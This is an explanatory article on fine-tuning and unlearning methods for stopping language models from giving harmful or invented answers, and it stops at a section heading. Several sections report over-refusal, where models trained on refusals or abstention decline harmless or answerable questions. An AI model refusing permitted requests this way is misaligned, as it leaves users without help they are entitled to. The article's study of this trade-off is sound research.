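# Removing harmful or hallucinated outputs from language models by fine-tuning on annotated examples, and what it costs at scale

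## What is removed, with what data, and at what cost

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, mostly gathered from the internet, and along with grammar and general knowledge it picks up things its developers do not want, such as insults, instructions for violence and false claims. It also produces falsehoods that nobody ever wrote, usually called hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support in the source the model is working from. Training a new model from scratch without the offending text is usually too expensive, and it would not help with invented facts, which were never in the text. Developers therefore usually train the finished model a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

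This kind of fine-tuning needs examples. An annotated pair is a prompt and an output labeled as wanted or unwanted. Researchers use the term unlearning for making a model stop producing given content without retraining it from the start, and they call the examples or texts whose influence should disappear the forget set. Almost every method also uses ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities. Papers call these the retain set or normal data; a plainer name is coherence data. The method is simple enough for a few hundred bad answers, but whether it remains practical for millions of words is much less clear and depends on which costs are counted.

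### Predicting the next token

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of quick, quicker, quickest, fast, faster and fastest, six words that need only four tokens (quick, fast, er and est). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

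Training scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Suppose the text is "My cat likes playing with the ball" and the model has read everything but the last word. If it gives "ball" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss of a whole passage is the sum of the losses of its tokens. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the loss, then adjusts them all slightly.

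During the original training, nobody has to label anything, because the next token in the text serves as the label. For fine-tuning, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out, someone has to supply the labels explicitly, and this annotation costs money.

### Raising, lowering and holding still

With a good answer in hand, training can make it likelier. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it uses the loss above without any change.

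Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights to increase the loss on a bad answer. The loss has no upper limit, which is one reason the procedure can wreck a model if it runs too long. If the unwanted word were "ball", training might lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.01. The 0.49 it lost would go to other tokens, and the method does not specify which. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, count this among the main weaknesses of gradient ascent. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, accept this limitation. They argue that a developer who has only bad examples can at most ask that the model stop giving bad answers, even if its new answers are nonsense or unrelated to the question.

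The remaining use of training data is to preserve the model's other behavior. One way is to keep training on ordinary text with the usual cross-entropy loss. Another is to compare the new model with the original using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the original model gave "ball" a probability of 0.5, "mouse" 0.3 and "string" 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The cross-entropy loss on "ball" is unchanged, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.17 because the probabilities of "mouse" and "string" have shifted. The KL divergence is the stricter check, but it requires the original model's predictions as well as the text.

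Put together, these pieces give the general objective:

L(θ) = F(θ) + λ · C(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, F is the forget loss averaged over the forget set, C is the loss averaged over the coherence data, and λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much the second term counts. Training looks for weights that make L small. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) presents this as the commonly used formulation, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still describes it as typical. The formula covers both gradient ascent, where F is the reversed loss on a bad answer, and supervised fine-tuning, where F is the ordinary loss on a substitute answer such as a refusal. Setting λ to zero means training without coherence data. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) instead attaches λ to the forgetting term, so a larger λ in that paper means more forgetting.

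### Why ordinary text is needed

Deleting a record from a database leaves the other records intact, but a language model doesn't store each piece of information in a separate place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can cleanly identify and delete a particular piece of information among a model's weights. The same weights produce the insult, the recipe and the French translation, so making the insult less likely also changes the other two by some amount. An objective containing only F would not penalize that damage.

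Coherence data accounts for only part of the damage. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) describes the loss on the retain set as an indirect constraint. This loss directly constrains only the behaviour that the coherence data samples. If the sample consists of English trivia questions, the model can lose much of its French while C stays low.

According to *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), a retain set typically has two parts: neighbouring data, which resembles the forget set but excludes the target, and general-knowledge data. For a model that should forget one author's life, the neighbouring data might cover the lives of other authors. The model is most likely to forget these by mistake, because the text about them is so similar. Yao and colleagues' normal data can consist of any benign prompts with any responses, written by people or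 by a model, and none of it has to come from the original training data. This helps companies that build on somebody else's model, since they usually cannot see its training data.

Some of the harm comes from the forget set itself. Ren and colleagues imagine a forget set about a book, *Watermelon on the Moon*, that contains the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Plain gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in it, including "The author of" and "was born in", which the model needs for thousands of other sentences. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that a substantial share of the tokens in unlearning texts are typically irrelevant in this way. A more selective forget loss would therefore not cause some of the damage that coherence data repairs.

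### Two meanings of "token set"

A token set is all the tokens that training must make less likely. The term has two meanings, and confusing them leads to mistaken claims about scale.

In one sense, the forget set is running text. *OBLIVIATE* (2025), for instance, defines it as a collection of documents, such as books or personal records. Its size is the number of token positions, counting repeats. If each word is one token, the sentence about the watermelon book has eleven positions. Each position is a separate prediction with its own context, and training lowers the probability of "1988" after those particular ten words.

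In the other sense it is a list of vocabulary items, such as "Watermelon", "Moon" and "1988". Its size is the number of different entries, however often each occurs. The list cannot be longer than the vocabulary, whereas running text can grow without limit. A forget set can therefore double in length while the list of distinctive words in it hardly changes.

Suppressing even a short list of tokens can do collateral damage. Lowering the probability of "1988" wherever it might appear would damage every true statement about that year. Tokens can also be fragments, so a listed item may be part of harmless words. In an example from Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, suppressing "est" to remove "quickest" would also remove "fastest". A list lacks the context that running text provides, so methods that start from a list need a rule for where it applies.

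### Harmful answers and invented answers

Yao and colleagues want a model to forget the general concept that the examples in the forget set represent, not only the exact answers, so that the effect extends to prompts the model has never seen. They name harmfulness and hallucination as two such concepts, although the two are less alike than this pairing suggests.

Harmful answers fall into recognisable categories, which gives a model a pattern to learn. Insults resemble one another, as do instructions for hurting people, whatever the weapon. A labeller can usually tell from the text alone that an answer is harmful, and a few thousand examples can plausibly represent many more. The boundaries are blurred, however. Bogen and colleagues observe that a harmless-looking output can serve a harmful purpose, and that there is no obvious way to turn an aim like "how to synthesize a toxic molecule"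 into a definite task for an algorithm.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) centre their account of hallucinations on the fact that some false statements, such as wrong birthdays, look just like true ones. They relate writing valid text to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and prove that a model's error rate after its original training is at least roughly twice its error rate on the sorting task. Models rarely make spelling and grammar errors because regular patterns make those errors easy to sort, but birthdays follow no such patterns. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no mistakes.

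Kalai and colleagues explain how false statements arise, not how to unlearn them, but simple arithmetic extends their point to unlearning. A model with no information about a person's birthday might spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Gradient ascent on one wrong date, even if it worked perfectly and affected nothing else, would raise the chance of a correct answer only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 364. The other 363 wrong dates would remain, and the process would have to be repeated for each person. A negative label therefore carries very little information about an arbitrary fact, whereas a single label giving the right date would be enough to correct the model's answer for that person.

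This argument is weaker for hallucinations that contradict the text the model is working from rather than the outside world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, and a summary saying that the regulator rejected it. A labeller can catch that error by comparing the two texts, and training a model to be faithful to some documents might well make it more faithful to others.

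More importantly, a model can learn to say "I don't know", which is one behaviour rather than a million separate facts. How far this can reduce hallucination depends partly on how hallucination is defined. Cossio sets out a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some questions, but the proof assumes a single correct output for each question and counts any other output as a hallucination, which would normally include an admission of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their work, Kalai and colleagues treat such an admission as valid. By that definition, a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator, and otherwise said that it did not know. Such a system would be nearly useless, but it suggests that training against hallucination is more likely to generalise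 when it targets the habit of guessing than when it targets individual guesses.

### Removing and suppressing

Bogen and colleagues divide "unlearning" into two aims, removing the influence of training data from a model's weights and suppressing content in its outputs. The standard for removal is a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten (the "forget set"). Suppression only makes the model less likely to express the information, which may still be in the weights.

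Neither aim guarantees the other. A model that never saw a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned the format of phone numbers. Conversely, suppressing an output may leave the information in the model. Ren and colleagues find no theory or direct evidence that gradient ascent truly removes anything, although many of its users intend it to. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that unlearning may act more like suppression.

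Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. A privacy law may require removal. For harmful answers, suppression may be enough, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, if it withstands users' attempts to get around it. For many hallucinations, removal is not a meaningful goal. A made-up birthday, for example, was never in the training data, so retraining without it would produce the same model. Yao and colleagues therefore aim to make outputs as different as possible from the bad examples while keeping ordinary outputs close to the original model's, rather than to match a retrained model.

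### Four kinds of cost

The first cost is labeling the examples. Yao and colleagues argue that bad examples are cheap to collect, because users report them and testers can provoke them, often with automated tools, whereas people have to write good answers. The argument is stronger for harmful outputs than for hallucinations, because someone who marks a birthday as false has to look it up, and so finds the correct answer too.

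The second kind of data, coherence data, requires no judgement about harm or truth, and each example costs little. Covering enough cases is expensive, because anything the sample leaves out has no direct protection.

Computing also adds to the cost. Each training step processes text from the forget set and usually coherence data too. Methods that use the KL divergence also need the original model's predictions on the coherence data. Time can matter as well as money. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay".

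Finally, removal can reduce the model's utility, which Ren and colleagues define as the ability to respond accurately to any input outside the forget set (the content it was meant to lose). No test can cover all such inputs, so researchers measure performance on a handful of benchmarks, and the measured loss can be smaller than the real one.

A developer can often reduce one of these burdens by accepting more of another. Adding coherence data may preserve the model's utility but requires more computing. Labeling single words instead of whole answers takes more work but spares the harmless tokens around them. A method may therefore scale well in computing but badly in labeling, or need little of either while the model slowly gets worse at other tasks.

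## Fine-tuning on desired answers

The most direct way to stop a model from giving a bad answer is supervised fine-tuning on a better one. The bad answer does not need to be in the training data, because it becomes less likely as the better one gains probability. The desired answer is usually a refusal for a harmful request, and can be either the correct fact or "I don't know" for a hallucination. Training on the correct fact affects the rest of the model very differently from training on "I don't know".

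### A few hundred refusals

In 2023, several popular open models had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse any. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca collection. When they gave it malicious instructions, 44 of the first 50 answers they read were unsafe.

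To make safety examples, they randomly selected 2,000 questions that hired testers had used to try to provoke a model. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword the questions as instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals, which they reviewed by hand. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and the desired answer was an apology and a refusal. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to the 20,000 general instructions, which served as coherence data, and trained a separate model on each mixture.

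Harmfulness, as scored by a second model trained on human ratings, began to fall with 100 safety examples. It fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, and 500 is about 2.4% of the training mixture. Ordinary ability hardly changed, with accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, at 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. Results were similar for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

The test instructions came from different sources than the training examples, so the models had learned a general tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden requests. One likely reason is that the written refusals resemble one another. Hundreds of examples that open with an apology all make the same few tokens more likely. But when Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions instead of the reworded instructions, the models complied with harmful instructions more often, so several hundred examples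 are enough only if they resemble the requests users will make.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models trained on more refusals also turned down requests that only sounded dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", from XSTest, a collection designed to expose this fault. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half of them, although its benchmark scores did not reveal the problem. These prompts are deliberately tricky, so an ordinary user would see far fewer needless refusals. All the models still answered general instructions. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

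Later tests also found that a small number of safety examples is often enough, and that adding more can make models refuse harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that if about 5% of the training data is refusal pairs, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that further safety examples improved safety less and less while noticeably increasing refusals of harmless prompts. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that write out intermediate steps before answering. It found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough, and that reasoning accuracy held steady at every dataset size up to 2,000.

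In the same experiments, the reasoning models trained without harmless examples complied with only 1.3% to 2.0% of harmful requests but refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. Adding 100 harmless examples significantly reduced these refusals but raised the rate of harmful answers to between 4.0% and 7.3%. The added examples therefore made the models somewhat less safe, but the gain in usefulness was much larger.

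The choice of harmless examples seems to matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca with 248 that shared the refusal-triggering features of the harmful training prompts. Models trained with the general set refused many harmless requests, whereas those trained with the 248 matched examples struck a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Requests about photography or weedkiller are rare in a general collection, so training with it does little to keep models answering them. This fits *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which attributes such failures to generalising from words or topics instead of recognising harmful intent.

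Developers can also change the wording of the refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on only refusal statements, only the reasons for refusing, or both. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless prompts at every training set size from 256 to 2,048 examples. This may be because a reason has to refer to what is wrong with a particular prompt, so models are less likely to extend it to harmless requests than a stock apology, which fits any prompt.

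The 2023 result on harmful outputs has held up. Fine-tuning on a few hundred to a thousand examples still changes how readily a model refuses. Over-refusal looks more like a result of poorly chosen data than an unavoidable side effect, although nobody has removed it completely.

### Rewriting the harmful text

Refusals work when somebody makes a harmful request, but they are less useful when a model drifts into insults while continuing an ordinary passage. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore took a collection of hateful statements about social groups, rewrote them into harmless text with a similar meaning, and fine-tuned models on the result.

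The procedure first prompts a three-billion-parameter model to rewrite each passage without the toxicity. A smaller model, trained on the hateful originals, predicts each next token alongside it. Where the two predictions differ, the procedure lowers the scores of the tokens that the smaller model favours most, with larger reductions for larger differences. It then generates several versions at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and closeness to the original meaning.

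Shao and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and checking whether at least one was toxic. For GPT2-XL, an older model, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18%, while the best competing methods reached 42%. For prompts that included disability, a subject they had left out of the training text, the share fell from 40% to 19%. Most of the effect came from suppressing tokens during rewriting, since fine-tuning on text rewritten by instruction alone lowered the share only from 54% to 48%.

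Fine-tuning also made the models' writing worse. In GPT2-XL's output, the number of different word pairs relative to length fell by about half. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is to a language model, rose from 7.46 to 18.42, which suggests much less fluent writing. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 40.9% to 38.6%. GPT2-XL lost only one point, but its score had little room to fall because it started at 31.8%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

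Shao and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to choose the rewrites and to score the finished models, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. The work also grows with the amount of text, since every passage needs several candidate rewrites. Refusals avoid this problem because one written refusal can affect the model's answers to many requests.

### Known and unknown facts

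The obvious remedy for invented answers is to collect the model's mistakes and train it on the corrections. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the facts in the training examples are new to the model. The study was not designed to test this remedy, but its results are directly relevant to it.

The researchers first had to establish which facts the model PaLM 2-S already had. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded its most probable answer and 16 answers drawn with some randomness, then sorted the questions into four categories.

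| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The most probable answer is never right, but a random one sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues classified the question "Where is Benedict located?" as Unknown because the model's answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, instead of the correct answer, Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown questions, and tested it on questions about other people and places.

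The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. This gave the developers a way out, because accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. If they stopped there, the Unknown examples did almost no harm. If they continued for 50 passes, the model memorised everything and its other answers got worse. A simple formula described the pattern well:

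accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are Unknown and learned)

If half the examples in a fine-tuning set are Unknown, learning all the Unknown ones should lower accuracy by about four points. The measured accuracy of a model trained on such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The damage was much worse when every training example was Unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the original model had answered reliably, fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The model learned the 6,142 facts it had been trained on, but it answered only 3.2% of the other Unknown questions correctly. Training on refusals generalized much better, since five hundred of them changed the answers to requests the model had never seen.

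A training file of corrections would consist largely of the examples that do the most harm when the model learns them fully, because a question the model keeps getting wrong is almost by definition WeaklyKnown or Unknown. Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model already got right some of the time, gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, apparently because it helped the model produce what it had already learned.

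### Why a correct answer can do harm

One explanation is habit. The cross-entropy loss rewards the correct answer whether or not the model had any basis for giving it. If a model has no information about where Benedict is, it should spread its probabilities over many places, but training pushes it to assign a high probability to one. After thousands of such examples, the model may learn to name something specific and plausible whenever a question has that form. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same risk, that imitation pushes a model towards confident answers beyond its reliable knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since unknown examples also hurt accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, which a false sense of where places are cannot fully explain.

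In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the harm on newer models but proposed a different cause. When they trained a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when they trained on known facts alone.

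They then invented place names and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned every invented fact in both cases. Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million with random codes lowered it by no more than four. Names between these two extremes lowered it by intermediate amounts. On this account, new facts overwrite old ones with similar names. The model stores Bergadena close to Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes Greece a more likely answer for Milan.

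The experiment is strong evidence against habit as the cause of this forgetting, since the habit of answering was equally present with both kinds of name. It is weaker evidence about invented answers in general, because Kaplan and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. A habit of guessing would show most clearly on questions the model could never answer, and their test contained none. Both explanations may be right for different errors.

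Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies. When every training fact of one type, such as the subject people had studied, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell too. Accuracy fell much less when the training data also included some known facts of that type, even with the same proportion of new facts. The researchers traced the errors to weaker attention to the person's name in the question, and recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding a few known facts late in training. A set of corrections made up only of birthdays the model gets wrong would be close to the worst case in this study.

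Kaplan and colleagues found two more remedies. The first, self-distillation, saves a copy of the model after a brief round of training on known facts, then uses the KL divergence to keep later versions close to that copy. It uses the training examples themselves, so it needs the copy's predictions but no separate coherence data. This reduced the loss on well-known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. The second remedy updates only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. This also protected old facts, but the model learned only about 1% of the new ones, so the method is useful for teaching a style of answer but not for correcting facts. As of 2026, the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found is therefore real but largely avoidable. However, none of these remedies enables the model to learn other facts from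 a corrected one.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Admitting ignorance is a single behaviour, so it should generalise as easily as refusal. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual method as finding out which questions a model can answer and training it to decline the others. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on their set in which half the questions were Unknown, replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know".

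The resulting model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right. Longer training no longer lowered the new model's accuracy on attempted questions. Out of every 100 questions, the ordinary model got 43 right and 57 wrong, while the new model got about 36 right and 22 wrong and declined the rest. Training removed more than half of the false answers, but also about a sixth of the correct ones.

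More recent tests show the same trade-off, sometimes in a more severe form. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents as well as from their own knowledge. Fine-tuning for abstention raised one small model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned model declined. This is another form of over-refusal, in which the model declines obscure questions instead of dangerous-sounding ones. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts instead of supplying the answers. Developers can then adjust the trade-off by changing the size of the reward for abstaining, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, but this does not eliminate it.

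In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) filtered individual claims within each answer. They broke 3,468 training answers into separate claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim, and sampled two replies per question from the model before fine-tuning. They kept a claim if at least two questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

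When they asked the resulting model for biographies of 500 people, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the number of supported claims fell by half, and the model refused 252 of the requests, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of these refusals were appropriate, because they almost always concerned people about whom the ordinary model had invented things. The model kept its general ability, though it declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

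They also trained three versions of one model with the same 302 written refusals, varying only the factual claims in the other answers. The version trained on only known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. The version trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims refused 13, and the version trained on only unknown claims refused 4. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that a few hundred refusals have little effect if the other examples train the model to assert things it cannot recall.

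Writing the refusals therefore takes little work, but deciding which questions should get them takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model 170 times for each question they sorted, more than 15 million runs in all. The results also apply only to the model tested. Unlike a request for burglary instructions, which calls for the same response from every model, a question about an obscure person calls for a response that depends on what the particular model can recall. Becker and colleagues therefore had to build separate training data for each of their two models. They consider their method more useful for diagnosis than for preparing data at scale, and say that large training collections will need a more efficient way to test what a model knows.

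## Unlearning harmful answers from labelled examples

Fine-tuning on refusals requires a person or another model to write the refusals. Yao, Xu and Liu considered a developer who has a collection of harmful answers but little computing power and no budget for writing better ones. They argue that this developer should prioritize stopping the harmful answers, because a single bad answer can lose a user's trust however good the others are. They published their unlearning method in 2023 and a revised version in 2024, and also applied it to copyrighted text and hallucinations. Many later researchers have used it as a baseline.

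### Three losses in one update

If a user asks "How can I hurt people most efficiently?", the most likely next token from a model without safety training may be "Gun", "Poison" or "Fire". In 2023 the standard remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF makes "Gun" less likely indirectly, by making better answers more likely, whereas gradient ascent lowers its probability directly.

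Yao and colleagues combine gradient ascent with two other losses. Each training step changes the weights θ as follows:

θ(new) = θ − ε₁∇F − ε₂∇M − ε₃∇C

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the weight of each loss.

The forget loss F applies gradient ascent to a harmful answer. It covers only the answer's tokens, which Yao and colleagues found much more effective than including the prompt's tokens too.

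M is the mismatch loss. It uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss to make unrelated answers to the same harmful prompt more likely. A question about hurting people might be paired with a sentence about the Gregorian calendar. Grammatical sentences then gain some of the probability that "Gun" loses. The code released with the paper, ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), draws five random answers for each harmful example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It uses both the correct and incorrect answers listed there, so the substitutes are fluent but not necessarily true.

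C is the coherence loss, the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on normal questions and answers. Yao and colleagues calculate it in the direction that heavily penalises the new model for giving a very low probability to a token that was likely under the original. They first tried the ordinary cross-entropy loss on normal answers, but the KL divergence protected the model better.

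### The labelled answers and the normal ones

The harmful answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built at Peking University. Yao and colleagues used an earlier version, in which each entry had a prompt and two answers, each marked safe or unsafe. Their code loads a training split named "330k" and keeps only the unsafe answers. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, labelled by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Models from the Llama family generated the answers in that version.

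Training used very few labelled examples. Each run lasted about 1,000 batches of one or two harmful answers, or at most about 2,000 answers. The number of different answers may have been smaller. ByteDance's code goes through the harmful and normal examples in parallel and restarts both lists when the shorter one runs out. The normal examples come from 70% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so with the default settings a run would use only the first 570 or so harmful answers, about four times each. If the published experiments worked the same way, they used several hundred labelled examples, about as many as the refusal training of 2023, which also had a large effect.

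Yao and colleagues found that the normal data should have the same format as the forget set. If the harmful examples are questions and answers while the normal ones are passages from novels, the model can learn to respond with nonsense to anything that looks like a question and behave normally on prose. It would then pass a test on novels without having learned anything about harm. A developer therefore has to find or build normal data to match each forget set, and cannot use one general set for every removal.

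### What the models printed

Yao and colleagues tested the method with all three losses and without the mismatch loss. They call the version without it plain gradient ascent, although it still includes the coherence loss. They applied both versions to two small Meta models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, and to Llama 2 7B. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful for 200 harmful prompts not in the training data.

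| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on BookCorpus | Plain gradient ascent | With mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 34.5% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 52.5% | 1% | 3% |

The effect extended beyond the training prompts. For Llama 2 7B, the difference between 1% and 3% is four answers out of 200, too few to show that either version is better.

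The low rates mostly reflect answers that were blank space or meaningless strings, not polite refusals. After plain gradient ascent, Llama 2 7B often repeated the fragment "texttt". It still received the highest diversity score in the experiment, 0.955 on unseen prompts. Diversity is the share of different tokens in the text, and a high score is supposed to indicate informative answers. The measure may have failed because the repeated fragments contain no spaces and could count as one long word.

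The models also gave useless answers to some reasonable questions. One test prompt from the harmful collection was "How do I decrease risk of getting hit by lightning?" The model trained with plain gradient ascent produced another string of "texttt", and the version with the mismatch loss left the answer blank. Both responses count as successes when the only measure is the share of harmful answers. In the 2024 version, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might cause refusals on normal prompts, but did not measure how often.

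A reward model, which is trained to rate answers, scored the answers to 200 normal questions. Higher scores are better, and Llama 2 7B scored −3.34 before unlearning, −4.25 after plain gradient ascent and −3.44 with the mismatch loss. A separate measure of similarity to the original model's answers favoured plain gradient ascent, at −0.69 compared with −1.32 for the mismatch loss.

In 2023 Yao and colleagues credited the mismatch loss with preserving ordinary ability, but they left this finding out of the results in the 2024 version. The evidence for it was weak. For Llama 2 7B, they gave the forget loss a weight of 0.05 in plain gradient ascent and 2 in the version with the mismatch loss, so the mismatch loss was not the only difference between the two runs. OPT-1.3B scored 0.6 points higher after unlearning than before, which they attributed to random variation in the sampled answers. Variation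 that large would exceed several of the differences between methods.

The normal test questions came from TruthfulQA, as did the coherence data. Even if the test questions were new, they resembled the ones whose answers training had preserved, so a good score is weak evidence of the model's other abilities.

### The judge and the baseline

The classifier used to identify harmful answers was itself trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yao and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it should make the classifier accurate on this kind of text. But the same labels then determined both what the model should unlearn and whether it had succeeded, so any gap in them would affect both training and evaluation.

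Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a different classifier they had trained on toxic internet comments. OPT-1.3B's harmful rate fell from 32% to 8% and OPT-2.7B's from 41% to 11%, reductions of about three quarters, compared with roughly nine tenths in the original experiment. The result supports the main finding, although this classifier is better suited to detecting insults than politely worded instructions for crimes such as burglary.

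The BookCorpus baseline is less convincing. The fine-tuned OPT models often answered questions with fragments of fictional dialogue. Their harmful rates fell partly because these replies rarely addressed the question, and their scores on normal questions dropped from −3.6 to below −5. Yao and colleagues had found that the format of normal data matters, yet they compared their method with fine-tuning on data in the wrong format. Fine-tuning on questions and answers, or on a few hundred refusals, would have been a much stronger baseline.

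### Are negative examples enough?

Yao and colleagues' claim that their method "only requires negative examples" is true in the narrow sense that nobody has to write a good answer to a harmful prompt. But every version in the table also trained on normal questions and answers, and the mismatch loss depends on grammatical answers that somebody has written. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent without the normal data, OPT-1.3B stopped giving harmful answers, but it also stopped giving sensible ones. Asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "Answer:" repeatedly.

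The supposed saving on labels is also uncertain. PKU-SafeRLHF contains safe answers alongside the unsafe ones, so anyone with the negative examples also had positive ones. ByteDance's code discards the safe answers. A company that has only users' complaints could still save on labels, but the experiments did not test that situation.

A good answer to a harmful request can take very little work to write. Yao and colleagues replaced the random answers in the mismatch loss with a single sentence, "I can't assist it." On OPT-1.3B, this left a harmful rate of 3% on unseen prompts, the same as plain gradient ascent, and the output was readable. They also suggest a simpler method, in which a program detects nonsensical output and replaces it with a stock refusal. Since one sentence was enough, the effort of writing good answers is a weak reason for doing without them here. It is a stronger reason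 when requests deserve an individual reply, such as a question about self-harm.

### Two per cent of the computing time

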